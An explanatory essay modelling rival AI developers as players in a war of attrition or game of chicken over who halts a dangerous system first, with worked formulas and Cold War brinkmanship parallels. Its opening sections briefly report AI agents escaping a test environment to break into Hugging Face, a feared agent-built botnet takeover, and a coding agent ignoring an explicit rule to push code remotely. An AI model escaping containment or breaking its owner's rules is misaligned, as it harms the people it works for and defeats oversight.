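# The war of attrition over which rival halts a dangerous AI system first

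## When does each rival want the other to halt first?

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which waiting harms every side and the last to give way gets the better outcome. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists have since used it for firms in a shrinking market that each hope a competitor will leave first. It may also describe developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two companies each run a system that could cause a disaster neither would escape. Both would be safer if one stopped, but each would prefer the other to do it.

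In September 2026 two of the leading developers came close to this position. Two months earlier, AI agents run by OpenAI had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, treated the break-in as a warning to every developer. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and said that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Both companies still released new models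 in September, even though a botnet of that size would hit them both, whichever one's agents had built it.

### The payoffs, and the game they make

To halt is to stop running or developing an AI system in a way that is hard to reverse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI, but in the waiting game a single company can halt. A shared risk is the chance of a disaster that would harm every rival, no matter whose system caused it. The disaster's hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ is 2% a month and January passes without disaster, the risk in February is still 2%, and the risk over a full year is about one in five.

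Suppose each rival gets a payoff of 0 if the disaster happens, 6 if it halts first (the first-halt payoff, L) and 10 if the other halts first (the outlasting payoff, F). The figures are invented, and for now only their order matters. Both companies survive in the last two cases, but the one that halts first gives up revenue and its place at the front, while the other picks up the customers. Both L and F already allow for whatever danger remains after one halt. If the two halt at the same moment, neither gains on the other, and each gets at least 6 but less than 10.

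This ordering is the game of chicken, in which two drivers steer at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each rival wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If the other side will run until the disaster, halting is better because it brings 6 and running brings 0. If the other side is about to halt, running is better because it brings 10 and halting brings less.

Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria without randomness: the first company halts and the second runs, or the reverse. The payoffs don't determine which one occurs. There is also a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each player chooses its action at random with set probabilities. Suppose a simultaneous halt has a payoff of 6 and each rival halts with a probability of 60%. Running then has an average payoff of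 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as halting, so neither side can do better by changing. But there is a 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, chance that both run, which leads to disaster even though neither side has made a mistake.

Two other games look much like chicken and lead to quite different behaviour.

| Outcome for one rival | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs, the other halts | best (F = 10) | best | second |
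| Both halt | second | second | best |
| It halts, the other runs | third (L = 6) | worst | worst |
| Both run | worst (0) | third | third |

In the prisoner's dilemma, halting alone is worse than running alongside a rival that also runs. Running is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both companies run, even though both would prefer that both halted. Neither is waiting for the other to halt, because each would keep running if its rival halted and also if it knew that its rival never would.

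In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, the best outcome for each company is that both halt. Each wants to halt if it expects its rival to halt, and to keep running if it expects its rival to keep running. Doubt about the rival can therefore stop them from halting, and a believable promise to halt removes that doubt. In chicken, the same promise encourages the rival to keep running, because it can then do so safely.

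A war of attrition adds timing to the game of Chicken. Developers can put off halting month after month, and they risk a crash for as long as they wait. With λ at 2% a month, a company that runs for one more month takes a 2% chance of losing the 6 it could have had by halting, an expected loss of 0.12. In return, it gains 4 more if the other side halts in that month. A strategy is now a date on which to halt if the other side has not, and a mixed strategy draws that date at random. The total wait can be long because the expected loss from each extra month looks small.

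The one-shot version for groups is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one member's sacrifice is enough for everyone, but each member prefers that someone else make it. With the same numbers, anyone who halts gets 6, anyone who runs gets 10 as long as somebody halts, and everyone gets 0 if nobody does.

### Four premises

The waiting game needs four things to be true, and AI developers do not always meet them.

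In a war of attrition, each side must prefer outlasting the other to halting first. For example, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post. Rivals benefit when a company gives up its lead. But the premise fails for a company that sees no benefit in being the last to keep running its system. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before the enemy can get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. A city that expects enemy agents would not want to own the only horse.

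Running the system must also add to a risk that both sides bear. The internet-wide botnet that Amodei described would meet this condition, but most everyday AI failures do not. For example, one of the coding agents that the newsletter's writer uses daily ignored a rule written in capitals and twice pushed code to a remote repository. That is a problem only for the code's owner, so it gives a competitor no reason to halt or to want anyone else to halt.

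Each rival wants the other to halt first only if one halt lowers the risk for both. If each runs an agent system with its own 1% monthly chance of breaking out and doing great harm, switching off either system halves the hazard rate for both owners. The danger may instead depend on how far the most advanced system has got. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models it that way. Disaster strikes as if the technology had crossed some unknown threshold, and only the leader's level counts. A laggard that halts therefore gives up profit without making anyone safer, unless the leader also stops.

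The last premise is that a halt is visible and hard to reverse. A company would meet it by withdrawing a popular model, letting its customers sign with competitors and giving up its data centres. Anthropic's delay of its next model does not meet it, because outsiders can't observe the delay directly and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day on which training starts. The newsletter still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had also disclosed a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

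In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also present a second model, in which either firm can pause and resume whenever it likes. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that secretly keeps developing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Pausing, withholding and switching off

Whether a halt lowers the risk, and whether anyone can see it, depends a good deal on what the developer actually stops.

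Pausing training prevents the next, more powerful system from being built but leaves existing systems running. Anthropic's delay did not affect its current models, as Rojas noted, and smaller-scale research continued inside the company, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). How much a pause improves safety depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, it comes from developing the technology, so stopping development removes the danger, and the firms can keep earning from what they have built. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it comes from how far the best existing system is ahead of safety research, so a pause that begins after capabilities have passed the safe level leaves everyone exposed until safety research catches up.

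A company that withholds a release keeps the system but does not sell it. After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, said firms were more likely to keep new capabilities from the public than to slow research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release costs the company revenue and keeps the system from customers who would misuse it, but it does little about a system that escapes from the developer itself. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test, so withholding a release would not have stopped them.

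Switching off a system already in use ends the danger of running it, and customers notice at once. It is also the most expensive of these steps, because the income stops the same day. The company keeps the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, and could restart it quickly, but customers who have gone elsewhere are hard to win back.

By this standard a six-week delay is not a halt, and Amodei did not present it as one. He wrote in his September essay that pacing did not mean halting model training. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

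### Is AI competition a prisoner's dilemma?

News coverage tends to assume that the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which a joint slowdown could make AI safer, but a lab or country that held back alone might lose to its competitors. That description also fits chicken and the assurance game, because slowing alone is a poor result in those games too. The games differ in what a lab would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped, and if it knew that they never would. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lab would keep going in both cases.

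*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online post, uses a short calculation to argue against the view that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button". Let winning be worth W and let a disaster cost D, both measured against a world where everyone has paused. A company that builds alone causes disaster with probability p, so building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, and pausing is worth 0. Pausing is better once p exceeds W/(W + D), which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma and above it an assurance game, so people who disagree only about the odds of disaster can disagree about which game it is.

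Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, find the same split in a race between two countries, each of which chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks) receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates against a slow rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game, where "both slow" and "both fast" are each stable, if c is larger.

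Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, because the beliefs that make winning attractive to a state, such as that it would bring a decisive military advantage, also make the race dangerous enough to threaten the state's survival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe four cases in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. When the cost of losing control is very high, both states pause whatever the other does. When it is low and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes, the states may face a trust game, or the frontrunner may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This last case resembles a game of chicken, except that the gap between the states determines in advance which one swerves.

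The developers' behaviour will not settle the dispute. They are plainly racing, but as Grace argues, this does not show that racing is the best selfish move. Their statements are also weak evidence, and they support different models. At Davos in January 2026, two lab heads favoured a pause if everyone joined it, which fits the assurance game. Amodei's November essay fits chicken better, since he insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first but also said that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Fudenberg and Koh derive a waiting game in *Racing to Ruin* by another route. At high risk, each firm in the model wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If news of a stop arrives after a fairly short delay, each firm would like to stop second and holds out until it knows that the other has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, racing forever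 becomes an equilibrium.

The RAND model doesn't produce a game of chicken because one accelerating country is enough to bring the full cost c. A country that expects its rival to accelerate adds no danger by doing the same, so it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues suggest a possible extension in which two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one. To illustrate with invented numbers, let A be 10, B be 0 and x be 0.2, and let the cost be 1 if one country accelerates and 5 if both do. If both stay slow, each gets 5. If only one accelerates, it gets 7 and its rival gets 1. If both accelerate, each gets 0. Each country now does better by accelerating if its rival is slow and staying slow if its rival accelerates, which makes the game chicken.

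The example works only because the second country to accelerate adds more danger (4) than the first (1). If the two risks were equal and added together, each country's best choice would be the same whatever the other did, and neither would have a reason to wait. The second country might well add more danger than the first if close competition pushes both to skip tests that a developer without a close rival would take the time to do.

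## How long do two rivals wait, and how likely is disaster first?

Maynard Smith's model of animal conflict describes how long two rivals hold out, whereas the game of chicken is a single choice. In the model, two animals compete for a resource by displaying at each other until one leaves. Both use up time and energy, including the winner. If every animal gave up after exactly ten minutes, one that stayed for eleven would win every contest, so a fixed waiting time can't last in a population. The stable behaviour is to leave at random, with the same chance in every minute however long the contest has gone on. If the resource is worth V and each minute of display uses up time and energy worth c, that chance is c/V.

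Tim Bishop and Chris Cannings extended the model in 1978 to other kinds of losses and rewards. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, allowed the two players to differ and worked out every equilibrium. In their model, a player who gives way first gets a lower payoff the longer they have waited. In an equilibrium where both sides hold out for a random time, the opponent gives way at a rate equal to how fast that payoff falls, divided by what the player would gain by outlasting the opponent.

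This rule applies to shared risk even if the rivals lose nothing month by month, because by waiting they risk losing everything.

### The two-rival model

As before, a company's payoff is 0 after a disaster, 6 for halting first (L) and 10 for outlasting the other (F). The hazard rate of disaster, λ, is 2% a month. Both companies are still running their systems, and one is deciding whether to halt now or hold out a little longer.

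As before, another month of waiting has an expected loss of λL, or 0.12, and brings F − L, or 4, if the other company halts in that month. Write h for the other company's halting rate, the chance per month that it halts of its own accord. The expected gain from waiting is then h(F − L), or 4h. The company is indifferent between halting and waiting when the two are equal:

λL = h(F − L), so h = λL/(F − L)

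With these numbers, h is 0.12/4, or 3% a month. No other constant rate is an equilibrium between equal rivals. If each expected the other to halt at a rate of 5% a month, each would gain more than it lost by waiting, so neither would halt, contradicting that expectation. If the expected rate were 1%, each would lose more than it gained by waiting, so both would halt immediately. But then each would do better by waiting a moment for the other to halt.

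Each month, there is now a 2% chance of disaster, and each company has a 3% chance of halting. The wait therefore ends at a rate of 8% a month and lasts 1/0.08 = 12.5 months on average. Disaster accounts for 2 of those 8 percentage points, so the chance that it comes first is 25%. Each company has a 37.5% chance of halting first, which gives it 6, and a 37.5% chance that its rival halts first, which gives it 10. Its expected payoff is 2.25 + 3.75 = 6.

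Each company expects 6 from the waiting game, the same as it would have had by halting on the first day. On average, the risk of disaster cancels the gain from possibly outlasting the other. If the companies had tossed a coin at the start and the loser had halted, each could have expected 8, for a total of 16 instead of 12. The difference of 4 is the 25% chance of disaster multiplied by the 16 that a disaster destroys.

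The average wait is 12.5 months, but waits vary widely. Half of all contests end within about nine months, while 38% last more than a year and 15% more than two. Because the halting rate is constant, two companies that have already held out for a year still face another 12.5 months on average and a 25% chance of disaster.

When the companies can halt at any moment, the chance of disaster is 25%, compared with 16% in the one-shot game of chicken with the same payoffs. Each company's expected payoff is 6 in both games. In the one-shot game, some of the waste comes from both companies halting, which happens in 36% of cases and gives each 6 when one of them could have had 10. When they can halt at any moment, they almost never halt together, so all of the waste comes from disaster. If the companies decide once a month and face a 2% risk after each decision, the chance of disaster is 24.7%, close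 to the 25% limit.

Hendricks and colleagues show that, besides the symmetric equilibrium, there are equilibria in which one player gives way at once and the other never has to wait. There is also a range of equilibria in between, in which one player gives way at the start with some probability, and if it doesn't, both give way over time at the usual rates. Suppose everyone expects the first company to halt on day one with a probability of one half. The chance of disaster then falls from 25% to 12.5%. The second company expects a payoff of 8, and the first still expects 6. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) point out in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* that much of the literature has concentrated on equilibria with random waiting. Random waiting is most plausible when the rivals are alike and nothing marks either as the one to give way, so rivals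 who differ may settle the matter sooner.

The 3% can describe what one company believes about when the other will halt, so neither has to choose its date at random. Each board may have firm reasons for its date that outsiders can't see.

### Why a higher risk leaves the total chance unchanged

The chance that disaster comes first is the hazard rate of disaster divided by the rate at which the wait ends for any reason, or λ/(λ + 2h). Put in the value of h and λ cancels:

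chance of disaster = (F − L)/(F + L)

With payoffs of 10 and 6, the chance that disaster comes first is 4/16, or 25%, whether the risk is 0.5% a month or 8%. At 0.5%, each company halts at a rate of 0.75% a month and the mean wait is 50 months. At 8%, each halts at a rate of 12% a month and the mean wait is about three months. Companies halt sooner when the monthly risk is higher, by exactly enough to keep the total risk the same.

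The chance of disaster is also 25% when the danger grows over time. Suppose λ is 1% a month in the first year and 4% a month afterwards. During the first year each company halts at a rate of 1.5% a month, and 38% of contests end, a quarter of them in disaster. In the other 62%, each company halts at a rate of 6% a month from the second year on, and a quarter of these contests also end in disaster. The total is 9.5% plus 15.5%, or 25%. It stays the same because a halt is three times as likely as a disaster at every moment. The only condition is that the danger must not fade away while both companies are still waiting, since the contest might then never end.

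λ cancels because waiting matters to a company only through the risk that builds up. The company earns no income and pays no bills while it waits, and it doesn't care whether it wins in March or in November. If λ doubles, the companies wait half as long on average, and the chance that disaster comes first stays the same.

The total chance of disaster depends on how much of the outlasting payoff the first to halt keeps. If it keeps 60%, as in the example, the chance is 25%. If it keeps 90%, the chance falls to about 5%, and if it keeps only 20%, the chance rises to 67%. Safety work that makes the systems less dangerous per month but doesn't change this share gives the rivals more time without lowering the total risk.

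At λ = 4%, the chance of a disaster within the first twelve months is 21%, and at λ = 2% it is 15%. Gaining time is still useful because the rest of the risk comes later, and something outside the game may end the wait before then.

### Brinkmanship

Strategists met the same problem in the Cold War. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because the war would destroy the side that started it. Schelling (1980), in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that first appeared in 1960, proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening to start a war deliberately, a state can take a step that might lead to war by accident, and leave the other side to end the danger by backing down. In his later book *Arms and Influence*, he compared the two sides to mountaineers near an edge, who can't credibly threaten to jump, but "one can credibly threaten to fall off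 accidentally by standing near the brink". According to History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, Schelling meant the climbers as a way round the credibility problem, which remains unsolved.

In Schelling's account, a state creates the risk on purpose to put pressure on its rival, and it can choose how large the risk is. In the two-rival model, the risk is a side effect of each company running its system for the benefits it brings. The companies also can't set λ. Even if one of them could raise it, it would gain nothing in the symmetric equilibrium, where a higher λ leaves both expected payoffs at 6 and the chance of disaster at 25%. Schelling's kind of pressure helps a side only if it changes which side gives way.

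Economists and political scientists later turned the idea into formal models. The closest to the independence result, judging by its subtitle, is Nalebuff's *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation* (1986). According to George Barnett's summary in *A blameless world* (2022), a newsletter chapter on strategy, Nalebuff argues that changes in conventional forces, command and control or military technology do not affect the risk of escalation in a nuclear stand-off. Nalebuff's examples included the deployment of nuclear submarines near Norway. Barnett explains that states behave like investors who rebalance a portfolio. When one side changes its forces, the other rearranges its own until the advantage is gone.

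Both results are neutral in the sense that a change in the danger provokes an offsetting change in behaviour. Nalebuff's states offset each other by changing what they deploy, so his result depends on how freely they can rearrange their forces. The companies in the two-rival model have nothing to deploy and adjust only how long they wait, so that result depends on their caring only about accumulated risk.

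In the two-rival model, each company knows the other's payoffs exactly, so neither can bluff about its resolve. Robert Powell's models drop this assumption. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) models a crisis between two nuclear states as a sequence of bargaining moves with incomplete information, partly to give firmer foundations to the idea of critical risk. A state's critical risk is the greatest chance of disaster that it would accept rather than back down. In the numerical example it would be 40%, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth the same as a certain 6. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell went further and made each state unsure of the other's resolve. He concluded that it is misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve, because the most resolute state may lose and a state may become less likely to win as its resolve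 grows.

Two of Powell's later papers relax other assumptions that the two-rival model shares with standard brinkmanship. In *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (1989), Powell considered states that inflict limited damage on each other to make the threat of more damage believable, instead of gambling on an unlimited exchange. In another paper, Powell noted that the balance of military strength plays almost no part in the standard accounts, and that this is largely an assumption. He let a challenger use more power, which also raised the risk. The nearest equivalent for AI developers would be a company that could choose a more capable and more dangerous system to win more customers. Both λ and F would then depend on the companies' choices.

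The recent paper *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* considers wars that escalate by accident and finds that this risk can raise or lower what states must spend on conventional forces to deter a rival.

### The thirteen days as a waiting game

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) analyses the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with the brinkmanship model that most resembles the waiting game. The United States had discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, demanded their removal and blockaded the island. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath define brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control", but they think the leaders' control was poor. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, a Soviet commander shot down another over Cuba although Moscow had not intended it, and the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo. So in their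 model each side can affect the risk only by conceding, just as a company in the two-rival model can affect it only by halting.

The game lasts thirteen days, and on each day both sides decide whether to concede. If neither does, nuclear war breaks out with a probability that starts at 1% and reaches certainty on the last day, when the United States would have invaded. Each side's payoff is 1 for winning, −1 for conceding and −C for war, where C is between 0 and 10 and known only to that side. A side with C below 1 prefers war to conceding, so it never concedes. On these figures, that is one side in ten. The three economists say the numbers are informed guesses.

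The side that dreads war most concedes first, so the players who remain are increasingly those who mind war least. If the Soviet leadership decided to give way on 22 October, as some evidence suggests, its C was about 4.3. By the final weekend only players with a C below 1.8 remain, and the chance that one of them concedes falls sharply. If the crisis is still unresolved that Saturday, the chance of disaster that day is near 50%, and the cumulative chance over the whole crisis is near 60%.

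That 60% is consistent with the two-rival formula because it applies to a crisis that has already lasted longer than most would. In the model, two sides drawn at random would both still be holding out after 22 October less than a fifth of the time. If both sides had been known from the start to have a C of 5, the middle of the range, and could have conceded at any moment, the two-rival model's reasoning would give a 20% chance of war.

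When the rivals know each other's payoffs, a year without a halt doesn't change the chance of one in the next month, but when payoffs are hidden, a long wait is evidence that the other side is tough, and the outlook gets worse the longer nobody halts. With hidden payoffs, the sides also no longer choose at random when to concede. Each side in the crisis game has a definite day on which it would concede, and only its opponent has to guess. Secrecy doesn't by itself make the total risk depend on λ, though. If the two sides could concede at any moment, doubling the risk in every hour would again make the same contest run twice as fast, leaving the total risk unchanged.

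Dixit and colleagues add a condition that Schelling also stressed. The side that makes the threat must be able to remove the danger quickly once the other complies, or the other gains nothing by complying. The Soviets could reasonably have doubted that the United States could do this, since American generals were still pressing for an air strike. In the two-rival model, L reflects this condition. A company that halts while its rival's system stays just as dangerous gains little safety, so its L is lower and the gap between L and F is wider.

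### When the rivals misjudge the danger

λ cancels out only if the companies know its true value, because they halt at a rate based on the risk they believe they face, while disasters arrive at the true rate. Suppose the true risk is 2% a month and both companies believe it is 1%. Each then halts at a rate of 1.5% a month, and the chance that disaster comes before either halts rises from 25% to 40%. If they believe the risk is a tenth of its true size, the chance rises to 77%. Overestimating the risk lowers the chance. If both believe it is 4% a month, each halts at a rate of 6% a month, and disaster comes first 14% of the time.

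Errors of this size are plausible. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the missile crisis as a young analyst, recalled that he and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. President Kennedy thought it was 20% on the day the blockade began, and later put it between one in three and even. Ellsberg came to think the higher estimates were right, because the junior staff had not known how much control the leaders were losing. Dixit and colleagues suggest that both sides may have held out so long because they underestimated the risk.

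Companies that misjudge the risk learn slowly from experience when the disaster can happen only once. If the risk is 2% a month, the chance of a year without disaster is almost four in five. Two companies will therefore find a quiet year normal whether they believe the monthly risk is 0.2% or 2%.

### Money earned while waiting

So far the companies have earned nothing by holding out. Let each now earn b a month while both are running, over and above what it would earn after halting. This income is a reason to wait, so the indifference condition gains a term. The loss from risk, λL, must equal the hope of outlasting the other, h(F − L), plus b. The halting rate becomes

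h = (λL − b)/(F − L)

If b = 0.06, each company's monthly income is 1% of the first-halt payoff. This covers half of the 0.12 expected loss from a month's risk, so a company is willing to wait with only half the chance that its rival will halt. Each therefore halts at a rate of 1.5% a month instead of 3%. The mean wait grows from 12.5 months to 20, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 40%. The expected payoff stays at 6 because the added risk of disaster offsets the income.

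λ no longer cancels, because the income arrives by the month and the danger by the unit of risk. A safer system makes each month's risk cheaper to bear while the month's income stays the same.

| Risk per month (λ) | Mean wait, no profit | Chance of disaster, no profit | Halting rate of each, b = 0.06 | Mean wait, b = 0.06 | Chance of disaster, b = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.1 months | 25% | 10.5% | 3.4 months | 28% |
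| 4% | 6.3 months | 25% | 4.5% | 7.7 months | 31% |
| 2% | 12.5 months | 25% | 1.5% | 20 months | 40% |
| 1.2% | 21 months | 25% | 0.3% | 56 months | 67% |
| 0.8% | 31 months | 25% | 0 | 125 months | 100% |

If λ is below b/L, which is 1% a month here, neither company halts. At 0.8%, a company that runs until disaster can expect to earn 0.06/0.008 = 7.5, more than the 6 it would get for halting. So both run on, no longer waiting for the other to halt, and disaster is certain in the long run, though it takes about ten years on average.

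Making AI systems safer reduces the chance of disaster over the period planners care about, though the last rows of the table may seem to suggest otherwise. With b = 0.06, the chance of a disaster in the first twelve months is 18% at λ = 2% and 13% at λ = 1.2%. A lower hazard rate always makes an early disaster less likely, but it also weakens the motive to stop. If nothing else ends the wait, the chance of disaster eventually catches up with the chance at the higher rate.

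Fudenberg and Koh arrive at a similar threshold in *Racing to Ruin* from different premises. A firm that stops keeps its existing profits, so it continues as long as further development would raise them at a percentage rate above the hazard rate of disaster. When each firm sees at once whether the other has stopped, no equilibrium ends before the point where a monopolist would stop, because a rival's progress only raises the return to a firm's own development. While profit growth exceeds the hazard rate, then, a firm would keep its system running even without competition.

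The value of b depends on what the halt involves. If a rival only pauses training, b is the growth that the next model would have brought. If it switches off its main product, b is all the income from that product.

The companies can also lose money by running their systems. If they lose 0.06 a month while they hold out, b is −0.06, each halts at a rate of 4.5% a month, and the chance of disaster drops to 18%. Impatience also leads to earlier halts and a lower chance of disaster, because a company that would rather have its final payoff this year than next loses something by every delay, whatever the risk.

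### Disasters that hurt the rivals, and disasters that hurt others

A payoff of 0 after a disaster may represent a company going bankrupt, with its shareholders losing only what they had invested. The disaster may be much worse for the people who run the company if it threatens their lives or their families. If a disaster lowers each rival's payoff from 0 to −K, then waiting risks L + K, the halting rate is λ(L + K)/(F − L), and the chance of disaster is (F − L)/(F + L + 2K). With K = 6, each company halts at a rate of 6% a month, and the chance of disaster falls from 25% to 14%.

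The rate at which the companies halt doesn't depend on the harm a disaster does to outsiders. If the disaster also does damage worth 100 to people who own no part of either company, the companies still halt at 3% a month, and disaster still comes first a quarter of the time. The expected damage to outsiders is then 25, which is more than the 16 that the two companies could share if one of them halted at once. Outsiders would prefer that both systems stop on the first day.

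Any part of that harm that the rivals care about counts towards K. If each company's directors gave the outsiders' loss 6% of its full weight, K would be 6 and the chance of disaster would be 14%, the same as if K came entirely from their own losses. So a small concern for others matters a good deal when the harm is large. It is harder to say how much that concern would affect a decision to halt when the directors answer to investors who may not share it.

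### Growing dependence on the systems

The payoff for halting first need not stay at 6. The longer a company runs a system, the more its customers, its staff and its debts come to depend on it, and the more a halt costs. Economists would call this lock-in, and in the model it is a falling L. The company that waits now loses in two ways each month. It risks a disaster, and if it halts later, it will get less than it would get today. The halting rate is

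h = (λL − dL/dt)/(F − L)

where dL/dt is the monthly change in L, a negative number when L falls. The formula is the general rule of Hendricks and colleagues, with the risk of disaster written separately from the change in the payoff itself.

Suppose L falls by 2% a month from its starting value of 6, while F stays at 10. At the start, the risk and the falling payoff each reduce a company's expected payoff by 0.12 a month. Adding the second loss to the first doubles the halting rate to 6%. A company that expects to become dependent on its system has good reason to halt before it does, and its rival knows this.

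Later the effect reverses, because as L shrinks, each company has less to lose by waiting and more to gain by outlasting the other. After about 17 months L is 4.3 and the halting rate is back to 3%. After nearly three years L is 3 and the gap between L and F has widened from 4 to 7. By waiting another month, a company now loses only 0.06 from the risk and 0.06 from the falling payoff, so each company halts at a rate of 1.7% a month.

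The companies' early hurry to halt outweighs their later stalling, so the overall chance of disaster is 21%, somewhat less than the 25% with a constant L. But in about 5% of contests both companies are still running their systems when L reaches 3, and from then on disaster comes before either halts about half the time. There is also a small chance that neither company would ever halt, even if disaster never came.

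The companies hurry only if they foresee the fall in L. Suppose L falls just as fast, but both companies always expect it to stay at its current level. They see no reason to leave early, so the term for the falling payoff drops out of their calculation. Their rate of halting starts at 3% a month, as before, and falls below 0.9% by the time L is 3. The chance of disaster over the whole contest is then 40%, almost twice the figure for companies that foresaw the fall.

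Growing dependence can also raise F, since a company that outlasts its rival may inherit customers who can no longer do without such a system. The formula uses only the level of F at the time, not how fast it is growing. If F rises to 14 while L stays at 6, each company halts at a rate of 1.5% a month, and the chance of disaster from then on is 40%.

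## Which rival halts first?

Two identical rivals are equally likely to halt first. Real rivals differ in how much they would lose by halting and how much they would gain by outlasting the other. One would expect the company with less to lose by halting to go first, but game theorists have had trouble deriving this because the waiting game has many equilibria. In the equilibrium where unequal rivals wait for random lengths of time, the company with more to lose is more likely to halt first.

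In this example, the two companies have different payoffs. Company A still gets 6 if it halts first and 10 if it outlasts B. Company B gets 4 if it halts first and 12 if it outlasts A, perhaps because it has no other product to fall back on. The risk of disaster is still 2% a month.

### When both expect the same company to halt

As in chicken, if both companies expect A to halt on the first day and B to hold out for good, neither gains by changing its plan, and the same is true with the roles reversed. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* proves that such equilibria always exist, however unequal the payoffs. The companies get 18 between them if A halts, but only 14 if B halts.

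To halt, A doesn't need to believe that B will hold out for ever. If A knew when B would halt, it would wait only if the chance of disaster before then was below its critical risk of 40%. At 2% a month, the chance reaches 40% after about 25 months. B would accept a chance of up to two-thirds, which takes 55 months to reach. Even so, B halting on the first day is still an equilibrium. If B didn't halt that day, A would expect it to halt the next day and so would keep waiting. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, points out that a side loses nothing by threatening to fight for ever if the other gives way at once.

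The companies' expectations may therefore rest on something unrelated to payoffs. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that a visible difference between the players can support very unequal behaviour even if it changes nobody's payoff. A custom that the newer company halts first would work as well as the opposite custom, provided both companies knew it.

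A recent accident might lead everyone to expect one AI developer to halt first, but there is little sign that people expected this of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, Axios reported, AI leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field, and a call for everyone to slow down doesn't identify who should go first.

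### Random waiting between unequal rivals

If nothing singles out A or B, both may wait for a random time, as identical rivals do. Each company's halting rate must then make the other indifferent between halting and waiting. This means that A's payoffs determine B's rate, and B's payoffs determine A's:

B's halting rate = λL/(F − L) with A's payoffs = 0.12/4 = 3% a month

A's halting rate = λL/(F − L) with B's payoffs = 0.08/8 = 1% a month

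The wait ends at a rate of 6% a month, so it lasts about 17 months on average. B halts first in half of cases, A halts first in a sixth, and disaster comes before either halts in the remaining third. B halts first three times as often as A, even though B would lose 8 by halting first instead of outlasting its rival and A would lose only 4.

It is equally odd that raising B's payoff for outlasting A from 12 to 20 makes A more stubborn. B still halts at 3% a month, because that rate depends only on A's payoffs, but A's rate falls to 0.5% and the chance of disaster rises to 36%.

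The arithmetic makes more sense as a description of what each company must believe to keep waiting. A risks 0.12 a month for a prize of 4, so it will wait only if it thinks B has at least a 3% chance of halting each month. B risks 0.08 a month for a prize of 8, so it needs only a 1% chance that A will halt. If both are waiting, A must be fairly confident that B will halt, while B needs much less confidence about A. But it is doubtful that both are waiting, because nothing in the payoffs explains why A should be so optimistic about a rival with more reason to hold out.

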